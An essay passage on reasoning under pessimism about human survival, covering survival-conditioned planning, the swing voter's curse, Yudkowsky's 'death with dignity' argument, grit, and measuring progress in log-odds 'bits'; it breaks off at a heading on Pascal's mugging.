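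Suppose she also thinks survival is nine times as likely if nobody can build such machines. Survival would then be evidence that nobody can build them, and so that humans are special. Her credence that they are special rises from 30% to 66% when she conditions on survival, and her credence that animals have equal moral weight falls to 0.66 × 0.1 + 0.34 × 0.8, or 34%.

The change is strange but follows from her other beliefs. How she treats animals today matters in every branch, so she should use the 59% for that decision, and the change gives her no reason to treat them worse. The 34% applies only to plans that would take effect if humanity survived, such as a fund for animal sanctuaries in the next century.

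The unlikely ways humanity could survive also tend to differ from one another. Suppose AI will cause extinction if governments behave about as sensibly as people expect. Humanity might then survive because governments behaved much more sensibly and heeded an early warning, or because they behaved much less sensibly and fought a nuclear war over a minor dispute, which stopped AI development. A plan to give governments more power over AI companies would probably improve the future in the first case and damage it in the second. If the two cases are equally likely and the effects equally large, the effects cancel out and the plan has no expected benefit, even though it matters a great deal in each case.

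A plan that would help in most of these futures may still not last long enough to do so. Someone who thinks current AI policy leads to extinction should expect that, if humanity survives, something has drastically changed that policy. A carefully drafted amendment to today's rules is unlikely to remain in force after such a change.

Together these points are a serious problem for a pessimist who wants to work on Flourishing, but they depend on the reason for the pessimism. If survival depends on one random draw, such as the random numbers a company uses to start training an AI system, the surviving branches can be ordinary apart from that lucky draw. Similarly, the patient who lives only if her cancer carries a rare mutation can plan her life after a cure with what she knows now.

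The same points apply to private planning. Selling shares for cash makes sense if, in most cases of survival, AI companies fail and banks stay open, but it achieves little if survival usually follows the collapse of civilisation. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* discusses a milder disaster, a default by the United States government on its debt. Its writer thinks a default would ruin anyone who had promised to pay out if it happened, and that a useful hedge would consist of food, gold and guns.

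### Branches where the act decides

Planning for survival and trying to bring it about require attention to different branches. Suppose a town behind a levee expects a flood. There is a 90% chance that the water will rise too high for anything to hold back, a 9% chance that the levee will hold as it is, and a 1% chance that it will hold only if the townspeople raise it with sandbags.

If the town lays the sandbags, it has a 10% chance of surviving, and the flood is mild in nine out of ten of the branches where it survives. Someone choosing seed to plant after the flood should plan mainly for the aftermath of a mild one. But someone deciding how high to pile the sandbags should think only about the in-between flood, since the sandbags make no difference in the other branches. If she planned for the most typical future in which the town survives, she would picture a mild flood and conclude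 that the sandbags were unnecessary.

The branches where an act decides the outcome can also be unusual in other ways that the chooser may overlook. Economists have studied this most closely in auctions and elections. In an auction for an oil lease, each bidder has a private estimate of how much oil there is. If they all bid their estimates, the bidder with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. A sensible bidder therefore considers in advance what winning would imply about the oil, and bids less. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1995), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, showed that a voter should likewise consider what it would mean if her vote decided the election.

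We can see how this works in a committee of three voting on a reform. All three members want the reform only if it is cheap. Ann and Bob both think it is 90% likely to be expensive, while Carla knows the true cost. Suppose Bob follows his best guess and votes against. If the reform is expensive, Carla also votes against it, and Ann's vote changes nothing. If it is cheap, Carla votes for it, and Ann breaks the tie. Ann's vote therefore matters only if the reform is cheap, so she should vote for it despite being 90% confident that it is expensive.

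Carla's knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose she is wrong one time in ten. Then there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the reform is expensive and she votes for it by mistake, and a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that it is cheap and she correctly votes for it. So Ann's credence that the reform is expensive, given that her own vote decides, falls from 90% to 50%.

In the original case, where Carla knows the cost, Ann's reasoning depends on what Bob does. If Bob followed the same reasoning and voted for the reform, Ann's vote would decide the outcome only when Carla had voted against it, so Ann should vote against it too. It is best for both of them to abstain and leave the decision to Carla, who always gets it right. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call the uninformed voter's problem the *swing voter's curse*, because she does better by abstaining than by voting for either side, even if voting costs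 her nothing. Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey report the first laboratory test of the theory in *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*. They found that people's behaviour supported its predictions, and they rejected the idea that people vote naively on their own information.

### Which worlds would one be saving?

Like Ann, a person who tries to prevent a catastrophe can ask what would have to be true if her efforts decided the outcome. Trammell (2018) raised this question in *Which World Gets Saved* with an example about war. Perhaps humanity is steadily becoming more peaceful, or human anger will always produce occasional world wars. An asteroid is as likely to strike a peaceful humanity as a violent one, but a nuclear war is much more likely to threaten a violent one. Efforts to prevent nuclear war may therefore mostly save worlds with worse futures than those saved by asteroid defence.

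Forethought gives a numerical example in which a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and a Flourishing of 19%, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and a Flourishing of 1%. If we think we are equally likely to be in either, expected Flourishing is 10%. If we then learn that our efforts prevented a catastrophe, the probability that we are in the badly run world rises to 38 / (38 + 2), or 95%. Expected Flourishing falls to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9%, so saving the world is about a fifth as valuable as it looked.

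With the same two worlds and starting beliefs, learning only that the world survived would make the future look better, whereas learning that we made the difference makes it look much worse. The well-run world has a 98% chance of surviving and the badly run one has a 62% chance, so survival is evidence that our world is well run, and expected Flourishing rises to about 12%.

How far this reduces the value of preventing catastrophes is uncertain. Trammell conceded to a commenter that preventing nuclear war might not differ much from deflecting asteroids, because wars can start by accident. Another commenter replied that if people's behaviour depends heavily on their circumstances, we can learn little from one near-catastrophe about how humanity will behave in the long run. Forethought gives a case where the correlation goes the other way. If a given amount of computing power can produce far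 more intelligence than we now know how to get from it, AI is more likely to take over, but a future in which it doesn't could also achieve more.

A third commenter found something "a bit fishy" about imagining only the worlds where one's own contribution is pivotal. Doing so is legitimate for calculating an act's benefit but not its burden, since the townspeople have to carry the sandbags whichever flood comes.

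### Chances that effort can move

Two outcomes can be equally likely but differ in how easily anyone can influence them. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a campaign for a bill in a city council. If the councillors are undecided, the bill might have an even chance of passing, and lobbying could easily change the result. If the mayor has already decided and the councillors will follow, the campaigners might still give the bill an even chance because they don't know what the mayor decided, but lobbying is much less likely to matter.

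The essay assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, by a small fixed amount α. If the chance of success is p, the effort raises it by about α × p × (1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. When we are unsure what p is, the expected rise is about α × [m(1 − m) − v], where m is the mean of p and v is its variance. In the undecided council, p is 50% and the expected rise is 0.25α. If the mayor's decision has made p either 5% or 95%, the mean is still 50%, but the expected rise is only 0.0475α, less than a fifth as much.

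This can matter even more to someone who gives survival a 2% chance. If the underlying chance really is 2%, a unit of effort raises it by about 0.0196α. But she might instead be 98% confident that the chance is only 0.04% and 2% confident that it is 98%. Her overall credence in survival would still be 2%, but the same effort would raise her chance of survival by only one twenty-fifth as much.

Forethought applies the model to MacAskill's argument and finds that uncertainty about how likely humanity is to flourish reduces the expected effect of work on flourishing by about 60%. The reduction for work on survival is smaller, in part because near misses with nuclear weapons show that survival was not guaranteed. This roughly doubles how promising work on survival looks relative to work on flourishing. The model assumes that effort shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the starting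 chance, and α can differ enormously between problems, so a very unlikely outcome may still be easy to influence if α is large.

In a shorter version of the essay, Forethought suggests, as a rule of thumb, that when several factors multiply, a person working on one should act as if she were optimistic about the others, because her success is worth most when they turn out well. In the example of the well-run and badly run worlds, only 5% of the worlds she saves by preventing a catastrophe are well run, but each is worth nineteen times as much as a badly run one. The well-run worlds therefore hold half the value of everything she saves and deserve half her attention, even though she will almost certainly never be in one.

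## Is it right to assume that the plan will work?

If it makes sense to act as though the other factors will turn out well, it may seem to make sense to act as though one's own plan will work. In his post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky gives this argument to an imagined questioner with a clever scheme for saving the world. Other people have strong reasons to think the scheme is hopeless, but the questioner says that if they are right, everyone will die anyway, so one may as well act as if they are wrong.

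The argument is valid if the plan is the only way to survive. Every act then ends in the same catastrophe when the plan cannot work, so those branches don't affect which act is best, just as the hopeless column didn't affect the climbers' choice. The best act is whichever is best assuming the plan can work, however unlikely that is, and nobody has to believe that the plan will succeed.

Suppose a cargo ship is slowly sinking in remote waters, with a flooded engine room and a dead radio. The engineer wants the whole crew to help him restart the engine so that they can run the ship aground on an island. He admits that they have only a 2% chance of repairing it, but says they will all drown if they can't. The captain would rather keep everyone at the pumps, because without pumping the ship will sink within hours. She doesn't know what would save them. A fishing boat might stray off course, a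 current might carry them onto a reef, or something might happen that nobody aboard has thought of. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some such lucky event, and a 60% chance that it would save a crew that was still afloat. Pumping then gives them a 3% chance of survival, compared with 2% for repairing the engine. The engineer's claim that they will all drown if they can't repair the engine is true only if they stop pumping.

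### The miracle one happens to want

Yudkowsky gives his questioner a similar answer. He expects that if humanity survives advanced AI, something will have gone better than anyone predicted, and some people will have been ready to use it because they had saved their resources and stayed realistic. He thinks this is much more likely than the specific miracle that someone's plan requires.

Part of the captain's argument is logical, since one particular piece of luck can't be more likely than luck of any kind. But the argument also requires that pumping help with enough of the other kinds, which depends on facts about ships. If a crew still afloat could use only a fifth of those other kinds, pumping would give a 1% chance, and the engineer would be right.

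As in the levee example, the captain needs to know how often crews survive because they pumped, and a description of typical survivors doesn't show that. Most crews that survive a slow sinking may have kept pumping simply because most crews pump. Yudkowsky thinks preparation makes a large difference, but he also warns that surprises usually make things worse. When engineers misunderstand something fundamental about a rocket, it tends to explode early and hardly ever flies on half the expected fuel.

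His next point is that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. The engineer may find that the fuel is contaminated, and then that the rudder has jammed. Each time he can say that if the problem is fatal they are doomed, so they should assume it isn't. The chance that all his assumptions are true shrinks quickly:

| Number of assumptions | 80% likely each | 50% likely each | 20% likely each |
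|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% | 0.032% |

The engineer's plan depends on five assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true if the earlier ones are, so it has about one chance in 3,000 of working. Pumping is more than ninety times as likely to save the ship, but he never compares the two because at each step he considers only the latest problem.

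Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions is a matter of logic, but the claim that people lose count of them is about behavior. Yudkowsky goes further and says that if the argument for betting everything on an improbable assumption worked at all, a person could use it exactly once. Taken literally, this is too strict. Five assumptions at 80% leave a better chance than one at 20%, and a plan with five unlikely steps may still be the best one available. The engineer's mistake is to ignore the combined probability when comparing the plan with others.

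### Hopeful estimates and harmful schemes

Yudkowsky thinks people also overrate plans in fields where nobody has experience. If a plan for controlling advanced AI seemed certain to work even to him, he would give it perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and if it seemed to have a 40% chance, he would put its real chance at zero. He compares the problem to building rocket prototypes and to computer security, and expects it to be worse than either.

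This could happen even to careful people. Suppose one scheme in a hundred would work, and reviewers approve 90% of the schemes that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. Out of 1,000 schemes, they approve 9 that would work and 198 that wouldn't. An approved scheme therefore has about a 4% chance of working, even though the reviewers judge most schemes correctly.

How large the discount should be is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky supports his figures with comparisons rather than a count of how such schemes have turned out. His drop from 40% to zero can't be a general rule for revising credences, because someone who knew that the plans she rated at 40% always failed should not have rated them at 40%. A discount also doesn't favour the captain if it applies equally to both plans. If each is only a tenth as likely to work as it seems, pumping still has the better chance, at 0.3% against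 0.2%. The discount matters when it is larger for one plan, perhaps because that plan has more untested steps, or when the plan has drawbacks that only a good chance of success would justify.

A desperate scheme can also reduce the chance of surviving by other means. Suppose the captain compromises and lends the engineer a third of the crew. With so few people, the engineer's chance of success falls to 0.5%, and the chance of surviving by pumping falls from 3% to 2%. The total is 2.5%, which is worse than pumping alone.

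Yudkowsky expects many desperate schemes to do more damage than this because of who invents them. A person who meets every objection with "otherwise we're all doomed anyway" will probably answer a warning about side effects the same way. Apart from character, there is also a logical reason to expect this. Someone who excludes every branch in which the plan fails also excludes the branches in which its side effects would hurt anyone's chances. In the discussion under the post, one commenter wrote that a cornered rat should always fight. Someone replied by asking whether the long shots he had in mind would ruin the remaining hope if they failed, and preferred the kind that wouldn't. A sailor who tinkers with the engine during his rest hours, without weakening the pumping, is trying a long shot of this harmless kind.

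### Breaking rules for a plan that will fail

Some schemes involve deceit or violence. Yudkowsky's questioner suggests lying to the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and raise money. Yudkowsky replies that the lie might be worth discussing if it would really save the world, but that it makes no sense to give up one's ethics and then die anyway. He adds that if an unexpected hope appears, people will have to cooperate quickly, and they won't trust anyone who has deceived them. The captain, too, will need the crew to believe her if she ever has to tell them to abandon ship.

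The point about trust concerns consequences, so an honest calculation would include it. The point about giving up one's ethics for nothing is a moral claim. It won't satisfy people who think lying is always wrong, because they don't care whether the plan would work. Nor will it satisfy people who weigh lies against lives, since they will answer that a plan that will almost certainly fail may still be worth a great deal. One commenter took this second view, saying that people should break moral rules if doing so improves the odds by even one in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, that would save 80,000 lives on average.

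Another commenter answered that most people who estimate such tiny improvements get them wrong, and often can't tell whether the effect is good or bad. Even if their mistakes are random and would cancel out on average, people adopt the schemes that look good to them, so they tend to adopt ones they have overestimated. Suppose ten schemes each seem to raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000. If only one does, and the other nine each lower the chance by a fifth as much, the ten together reduce it.

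Yudkowsky thinks some people overlook the bad effects because they don't classify them as consequences. If they are asked to calculate whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count the money but not what would happen to banks if everyone did it. The same people would raise that question if they were asked informally whether the robbery was a good idea. He advises them to trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong instead of calculating expected utility.

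### Comfortable improbabilities and necessary steps

Ladish recognises that his advice to play to one's outs could encourage people to bet on a favourite plan. To prevent this, he separates "comfortable improbabilities" from things that must go right for anyone to survive.

The difference explains when the questioner's argument works. Suppose the ship's last sound bulkhead is under strain, and the ship will sink at once if it breaks, whatever the crew does. The crew can then plan as though it will hold, even if it probably won't, because their choices make no difference if it breaks. The captain and the engineer both need the bulkhead to hold, but they don't both need the engine, so assuming they can repair it is a comfortable improbability. One way to test an assumption is to suppose it is false and ask whether anything could still save the people involved.

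This test is hard to apply because people in real danger seldom know all their outs. A step can look necessary only because nobody has thought of a way around it. Suppose researchers in a fatal epidemic are 90% sure that any cure must use a certain protein. There is a 2% chance that the protein is stable enough, and if it is, their project would find a cure half the time, so the project has a 1% chance of success. That leaves a 10% chance that some other kind of cure exists. If it does, a broader project would have a 20% chance of finding it, so the broader project has a 2% chance of success. The researchers should choose the broader project, even though they are 90% sure it can't work.

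When no out is visible, Ladish warns against settling for whatever comes closest to one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described someone who sticks with a hopeless plan instead of looking for a better one. They decide early in life to build a time machine because its value would be immense. As the evidence against time travel mounts, the stakes seem too high for them to consider stopping, so they keep making plans that make sense only if time travel is possible, when they might have invented a flying car instead.

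### The climber who has to jump

In the examples so far, confidence has had no effect on whether the plan works. The American philosopher William James described a case where it does affect the outcome in his essay "The Sentiment of Rationality", which Lee (1999) quotes in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap. He has never made one like it, so he has no evidence that he can. If he feels confident, his nerve holds and he gets across. If he thinks it would be wrong to believe without evidence, he hesitates until he is exhausted and trembling, jumps in despair and falls.

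James told the story again in *Is Life Worth Living?*, published in the *International Journal of Ethics* in October 1895. He concluded that the climber will be right whether he believes he will make the leap or believes he will fail, because his belief helps make the outcome happen.

Suppose the climber's real chance of making the leap is 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is his confidence that he will succeed. With no confidence he has a 20% chance, and with complete confidence an 80% chance. His confidence matches his real chance only if b = 0.2 + 0.6b, which gives b = 50%. So a climber who judges his chance accurately will survive half the time, while one who is wrongly certain of success will survive 80% of the time, an improvement of thirty percentage points. James's climber would be right whichever he believed only if certainty guaranteed success and complete doubt guaranteed failure.

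This case for confidence depends on the leap being the only escape, because a belief that helps someone carry out a plan can also lead them to choose a worse one. Suppose the climber could instead edge along a ledge that offers a 90% chance of getting down. If he is already certain the leap will work, he may well jump, even though his chance as a confident jumper is only 80%. He would do better to compare the two chances first, and work up his confidence only if there were no ledge.

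The climber's success depends partly on his own nerve. Confidence might also improve the ship's odds by steadying the engineer's hands or persuading the crew to work through the night. But it can't fix a cracked engine block, or a plan for controlling AI that is based on a mistake about how the system works, and it makes such faults harder to notice.

Confidence can make success less likely. In *Grit*, the philosophers Morton and Paul (2019) accept that confidence is most of what a public speaker needs. But they argue that most hard goals depend more directly on things like practice, effort and sacrifice, and that an overconfident person is less likely to notice that she needs them. They therefore doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs explain much about how people achieve long-term goals.

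### How much bad news should it take?

Morton and Paul's own defence of persistence doesn't depend on belief making itself true. By *grit* they mean whatever leads some people to continue with a hard project after setbacks that make others stop. They argue grit is more than willpower. A doctoral student whose papers keep getting rejected may quit because each rejection is evidence that she won't succeed, rather than because she gives in to temptation.

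An experiment they cite, by Zachary Estes and Sydney Felker, shows how low confidence can lead people to give up too easily. Men usually do better than women on tests of spatial reasoning, but the difference disappeared when participants had to answer every question, which kept confidence from affecting who finished the test.

If people dropped a goal as soon as another looked more promising, they would finish few long projects, because nearly all long projects have periods when the prospects look poor. One remedy is to refuse to reconsider, but then a person can't tell when she should stop. The philosopher Berislav Marušić offers another: someone who has sincerely resolved to do something that is up to her should believe she will do it, whatever the statistics suggest. Morton and Paul object that people who need grit usually don't know whether success is up to them. A new doctoral student,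 for example, can't yet tell if continued effort will be enough.

They propose instead that committing to a goal raises a person's *evidential threshold*, the strength of evidence she needs before she changes her mind about her chances. Before a student has chosen a subject, one disastrous essay may be enough for her to rule out English, but once she has committed to physics, one bad exam should not convince her that she can't do it. An outsider with the same evidence might reasonably give up on her sooner, because he has no project to protect from a passing loss of confidence.

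This requires that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, which some philosophers deny. Morton and Paul think it often can when the goal is distant and has no fixed deadline. A person may then have a standard that helps her persist, as long as that standard is also a reasonable way to find the truth.

She still has to take the bad exam into account by studying differently and keeping track of further results. If enough of them are bad, she should lower her expectations sharply. The higher threshold applies to good news too, which protects her from brief overconfidence. The threshold also doesn't change what her earlier evidence meant. If an adult has often tried to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed, resolving to become a world-class runner doesn't make it reasonable to expect that career.

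For the same reason, their account does little to help the ship's engineer, who knew the engine was almost certainly beyond repair before he committed to fixing it. Carrying on after a few failures is more reasonable for someone whose prospects were unclear at the start and who is working on a step that any success would require.

*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) raises the problem of how a person's reasoning before she commits to a goal connects with her reasoning afterwards. On Morton and Paul's view, a student might rule out physics because of a bad exam result on Monday, but continue with it after the same result on Tuesday if she had enrolled in between. They would say that her need for protection against despair began when she enrolled. A critic can still ask why this need should affect how strongly the exam result counts as evidence.

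Morton and Paul say that, in ordinary cases, acting as if a plan will work without believing it will is like climbing a ladder you believe is unsafe. A would-be novelist who thinks she has almost no chance, but acts as if success were likely, could lose years she might have spent on something else. They find hope easier to justify when a person has no good alternatives, as in serious illness or unjust imprisonment. They also mention the philosopher Jacob Ross's argument that it can be rational to accept an unlikely theory if the choice matters much more under that theory. They say that even if Ross is right, his argument would help only someone who values success in her goal far more than success in anything else she could do.

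People facing extinction may meet both descriptions. But the captain wants to survive as much as the engineer does, and she has no good alternatives either. So these exceptions justify, at most, continuing to try to save the ship. They give no reason to prefer the engineer's plan to the captain's.

### Persisting and giving up

Persistence seems to help in ordinary life, though it isn't clear how much. According to Morton and Paul, people who score highly on measures of grit are more likely to complete the initial training at West Point, the American military academy, and do better in the National Spelling Bee. They also cite a 2017 review of such studies by Credé, Tynan and Harms that gives reasons to doubt the effect is large. Cadets and spellers have a fair chance of success, so these results may not apply to goals that are almost out of reach.

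Persisting is also riskier for people who would struggle to recover from failure. Morton and Paul describe a low-income student who refuses to drop a class and then fails it. A richer student might retake the class, but this student could lose his funding and have to leave college. They suggest that people in his position may do better to keep taking signs of failure seriously even after committing to a goal. A crew with a few hours of strength left has a similar reason to abandon a failing plan early.

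Quartz's *Knowing when to quit is as important as having grit* recommends "goal adjustment", which means letting go of an unattainable goal and then taking up another. *Giving Up* (2026) adds that failing and quitting teach people things about their abilities and interests that they could not have learned by reflection, and that these lessons can be valuable even if it would have been rational to continue. Hardly anything could replace survival as a goal, but the engineer can give up on the engine and still try to survive. If he finds after an hour that the block is cracked, he has learned something useful and can go back to the pumps.

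### Dignity, hope and peace of mind

People who agree about the odds, and even about the strategy, can still disagree about the attitude to take. Under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that trying to help humanity die with dignity was "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds or the best course of action. He expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a future he wanted. And if humanity did survive, he didn't want to look back and find that dignity had become his goal. Ladish similarly says that thinking about a wonderful future helps him get up in the morning, and that he no longer lets his mood follow his estimate of the odds.

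The AI safety researcher TurnTrout accepted Yudkowsky's pessimism for the sake of argument and objected only to dignity as a motivation. He imagines a man whose mother is starving inside a professionally secured vault, which the man knows he will probably fail to open. If the man looks for a dignified attempt, he may settle for one that only looks respectable. He is more likely to notice that the door was badly installed if he looks for a way to get her out. TurnTrout adds that a person can feel strong and cheerful without expecting to win, because feelings are not beliefs. One reader worried that he would become so eager to win that he would forget how little of the situation he could see.

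A colleague of Yudkowsky's thought that each attitude guards against a different danger. AI_WAIFU worried about losing motivation, while Yudkowsky worried about losing touch with reality. Since people differ, the colleague suggested that they try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them. This seems sensible, because the dispute is about what motivates people, and the participants argued mostly from their own experience. One weakness of this test is that a person who has lost touch with reality may feel that the attitude is working very well.

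*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* says humanity's chance of survival may be around 3% or 5%, and compares the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness. It rejects the thought that the world is doomed "but my plan will work" as a distortion that leads to bad plans. It also rejects pushing the danger out of mind, since someone who never thinks about it lives much like someone who doesn't believe in it. It advises readers to let the fear and grief come without trying to escape them, and to enjoy meals, music and family anyway.

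They also notice the opposite temptation, to assume that every plan will fail. Certain doom can be easier to bear than uncertainty, and a person without hope has less to fear from bad news. Assuming failure can therefore be as convenient as assuming that one's own plan will succeed, and it also excuses people from trying.

*You will be OK* gives nearly the opposite advice about where to direct attention. Its writer, who works on AI safety at an AI company, says that people who can't change the probability of a catastrophe should concentrate on the outcomes in which it doesn't happen. Americans and Russians went about their lives during the Cold War even though a nuclear war could have killed them. When people have some control over a danger, as with car accidents, they should take sensible precautions such as wearing a seatbelt and then stop thinking about it. In a January 2026 addendum,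 the writer calls "I will be OK" a working hypothesis for daily life. Adopting it does not mean assuming that any plan for AI will succeed, and the writer still wants governments and companies to prepare for the worst.

One commenter pointed out that people avoid smoking even though most smokers probably won't die of lung cancer, so a bad outcome can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. The writer agreed, as long as people can do something about the outcome. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, said that for young people the uncertainty itself is the problem. Experts disagree so widely about AI that nobody knows which future to prepare for, and few people have the means to prepare for all of them.

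The working hypothesis also suits high estimates of the odds of survival better than low ones. *You will be OK* says a very good future is the most likely outcome, and someone who shares that view will make few mistakes by living as if it were certain. In the earlier avocado example, a gardener who is sure of surviving should plant six trees. If she thinks her chance is between 3% and 5%, she should plant one or two, so assuming she will be fine would lead her to plant at least four too many.

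## How much is a small rise in a tiny chance worth?

If the captain of the sinking ship keeps her crew at the pumps, they have a 3% chance of survival. Suppose repairing a second pump would raise this to 6%. She could measure the gain as three percentage points or as a doubling, but 6% is better than 3% on any scale. The scale matters when she compares the repair with a different kind of option, such as a gamble that will probably achieve nothing but might make rescue likely.

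Someone who follows expected value judges a rise in the chance of survival by how many percentage points it adds. Yudkowsky's measure of dignity is based on doublings of the odds instead. Some philosophers hold that people should, or at least may, treat chances below a certain threshold as zero. Following these different rules can lead to very different choices when survival is unlikely.

### The logistic curve

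A 20% chance of survival means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4, and the log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. If we use logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a *bit*. With p for the chance of survival and L for the log odds in bits,

L = log₂[p / (1 − p)], and therefore p = 1 / (1 + 2^(−L)).

The second equation describes the *logistic curve*. It is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steepest in the middle, so one more bit adds very different amounts to the chance of survival depending on the starting point:

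| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Two in a million | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 20% | 33.3% | 13.3 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Yudkowsky had used this curve in an earlier dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. The head of the project has barely thought about fraud, so Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him. Amber says that even raising the chance of a secure system from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. Coral replies that advice doesn't add ten percentage points to the chances of a project like this. If the odds against it are a million to one, good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one, and both chances round to 0.0%. She thinks it would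 be much more worthwhile to help a project with a 15% chance. By the formula above, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise that project's chance to 47%.

Coral advises giving up on what can't be saved, and perhaps backing a different drone company. Yudkowsky couldn't recommend this when he applied the curve to human extinction, because there is only one humanity. In his post on dying with dignity, he proposed counting bits instead. A project that raised humanity's chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million would earn one bit of dignity, although both chances round to zero.

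His reasons were partly psychological. According to *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, people who care about survival but see no way to make it likely often do nothing. They could change this reaction, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that something they do will probably work, but one false belief tends to lead to others, and then to bad decisions. Or they could adopt a goal on which they can make progress, such as adding bits. The post presents the new goal as less harmful than the false belief, but warns that the best policy for achieving it may not be the best one for survival.

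### When counting bits gives the wrong answer

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% scores the same on this measure as raising it from 50% to 66.7%. With 8 billion people alive, the first increase saves about 8 million lives on average and the second about 1.3 billion, or 167 times as many. Someone choosing when in her life to work hardest would make a serious mistake if she treated the two increases as equally valuable.

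Yudkowsky avoids this mistake when judging his own effort. He writes that he fought hardest, and partly burned himself out, when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, because effort changes the chance more at that point than when it is close to zero. Now that he thinks it is close to zero, he allows himself to try a little less hard, which is also the right choice by expected value.

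Bits can also mislead someone choosing between a safe project and a risky one. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. The safe project will certainly double the odds, which brings the chance to 0.2%. The risky project has one chance in fifty of raising it to 50%, and otherwise changes nothing. Overall, the risky project gives a 1.1% chance of survival, more than five times as much as the safe one. But going from 0.1% to 50% takes about ten bits, so a one-in-fifty chance of that is worth only 0.2 bits on average. Someone maximising her average number of bits would choose the safe project.

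A commenter under Yudkowsky's post found an even stranger consequence. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%. The average is 0.55%, which is better than a flat 0.5%. But if we average their log odds and convert the result back, we get only about 0.3%, so a person who ranks options by average log odds will prefer the flat 0.5%. She will also have a reason to avoid finding out which chance is the true one, because her score is higher while she doesn't know. This is a problem because people in danger need whatever free information they can get about it.

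She can avoid these errors by working out her overall chance of survival first and converting it into bits at the end. Log odds rise whenever the chance rises, so both rank her options in the same order. Bits are then a harmless way to describe progress, though they still don't measure how much a step is worth.

### Small steps that add up

A reply in the same discussion defended pursuing bits by comparing it to gambling. A gambler who expects to make many bets shouldn't stake all her money each time on a 51% chance of doubling it, because after five such bets she would have a 97% chance of being broke. She does better by risking a fraction of her money on each bet. Similarly, the reply suggests, a person who expects many opportunities to multiply humanity's odds, but none to add a large amount of probability at once, should take those opportunities until she is past the flat part of the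 curve. Her long-term goal is still to raise the chance of survival itself.

Early steps can add more to the chance of survival than they seem to. Starting from 0.1%, ten bits raise the chance to 50.6%. If any one is missing, the chance is 33.9%. The first bit adds just 0.1 percentage points on its own, but it adds nearly 17 if the other nine arrive.

A person who was sure that nine more bits would arrive shouldn't have put humanity's chance at 0.1% in the first place. As the commenter also pointed out, nobody can consistently expect her own estimate to rise, because if she does, she should raise it now. A pessimist can therefore give only a small credence to a long run of successes, but even a small credence makes her own bit worth more. If she thinks it 1% likely that the other nine bits will arrive and 99% likely that none will, her own bit adds 0.01 × 16.7 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.27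 points, nearly three times what it would add alone.

Yudkowsky expects only a few more bits, followed by more bad news. If he is right, the early bits matter mainly because something he hasn't foreseen might supply the rest.

### Doubt about one's own pessimism

The pessimist may also be wrong about how bad things already are. Suppose her best analysis puts humanity's chance of survival at one in a million, but she is only 90% confident in it. She gives the other 10% to a more hopeful view, on which the chance is 20%. Her overall estimate is then 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or almost exactly 2%, which is 20,000 times the figure from her best analysis. Speyer warns in *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* against confusing the chance according to one's best model with the chance after allowing for what one doesn't know.

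Now suppose a project would add one bit whichever view is correct. If the grim view is correct, the project raises the chance by 0.0001 percentage points, which contributes 0.00009 points when weighted by 90%. If the hopeful view is correct, it raises the chance from 20% to 33.3%, which contributes 1.33 points when weighted by 10%. The project therefore raises her overall chance from 2% to about 3.3%, and more than 99.99% of the increase comes from the hopeful view, which she thinks is probably wrong.

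This is a good reason to choose projects mainly by how much they would help if the hopeful view is correct. A project that helped only under the grim view would have to add about fourteen bits to be worth as much as one that added a single bit under the hopeful view. If she averaged bits instead, a bit under the grim view would count for 0.9 and a bit under the hopeful view for 0.1, so she would spend her time on the case in which she can achieve almost nothing.

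The calculation also counts against desperate schemes. Suppose a scheme would add ten bits if the grim view is correct, because almost any disruption would be an improvement, but would remove one bit if the hopeful view is correct. Under the grim view, which she is 90% confident in, the scheme multiplies the chance of survival by about a thousand, but this adds only 0.09 percentage points to her overall estimate. Under the hopeful view, it lowers the chance from 20% to 11.1%, which lowers her overall estimate by 0.89 points. The scheme is a bad bet even though it would probably improve the odds.

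None of this makes the hopeful view more likely to be true. The pessimist should still expect humanity to die out, and when she decides how much to give up for the project, she should use 1.3 points, not 13.3. She also needs a reason to give the hopeful view a 10% chance, such as disagreement from well-informed people. Anyone can imagine a view on which their own work would be very effective, but imagining it isn't evidence for it.

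A lower credence in the hopeful view would make the project worth less, but would hardly change which view matters more. Even if she gave the hopeful view only one chance in a thousand, it would account for 99% of the project's benefit.

### Pascal's mugging

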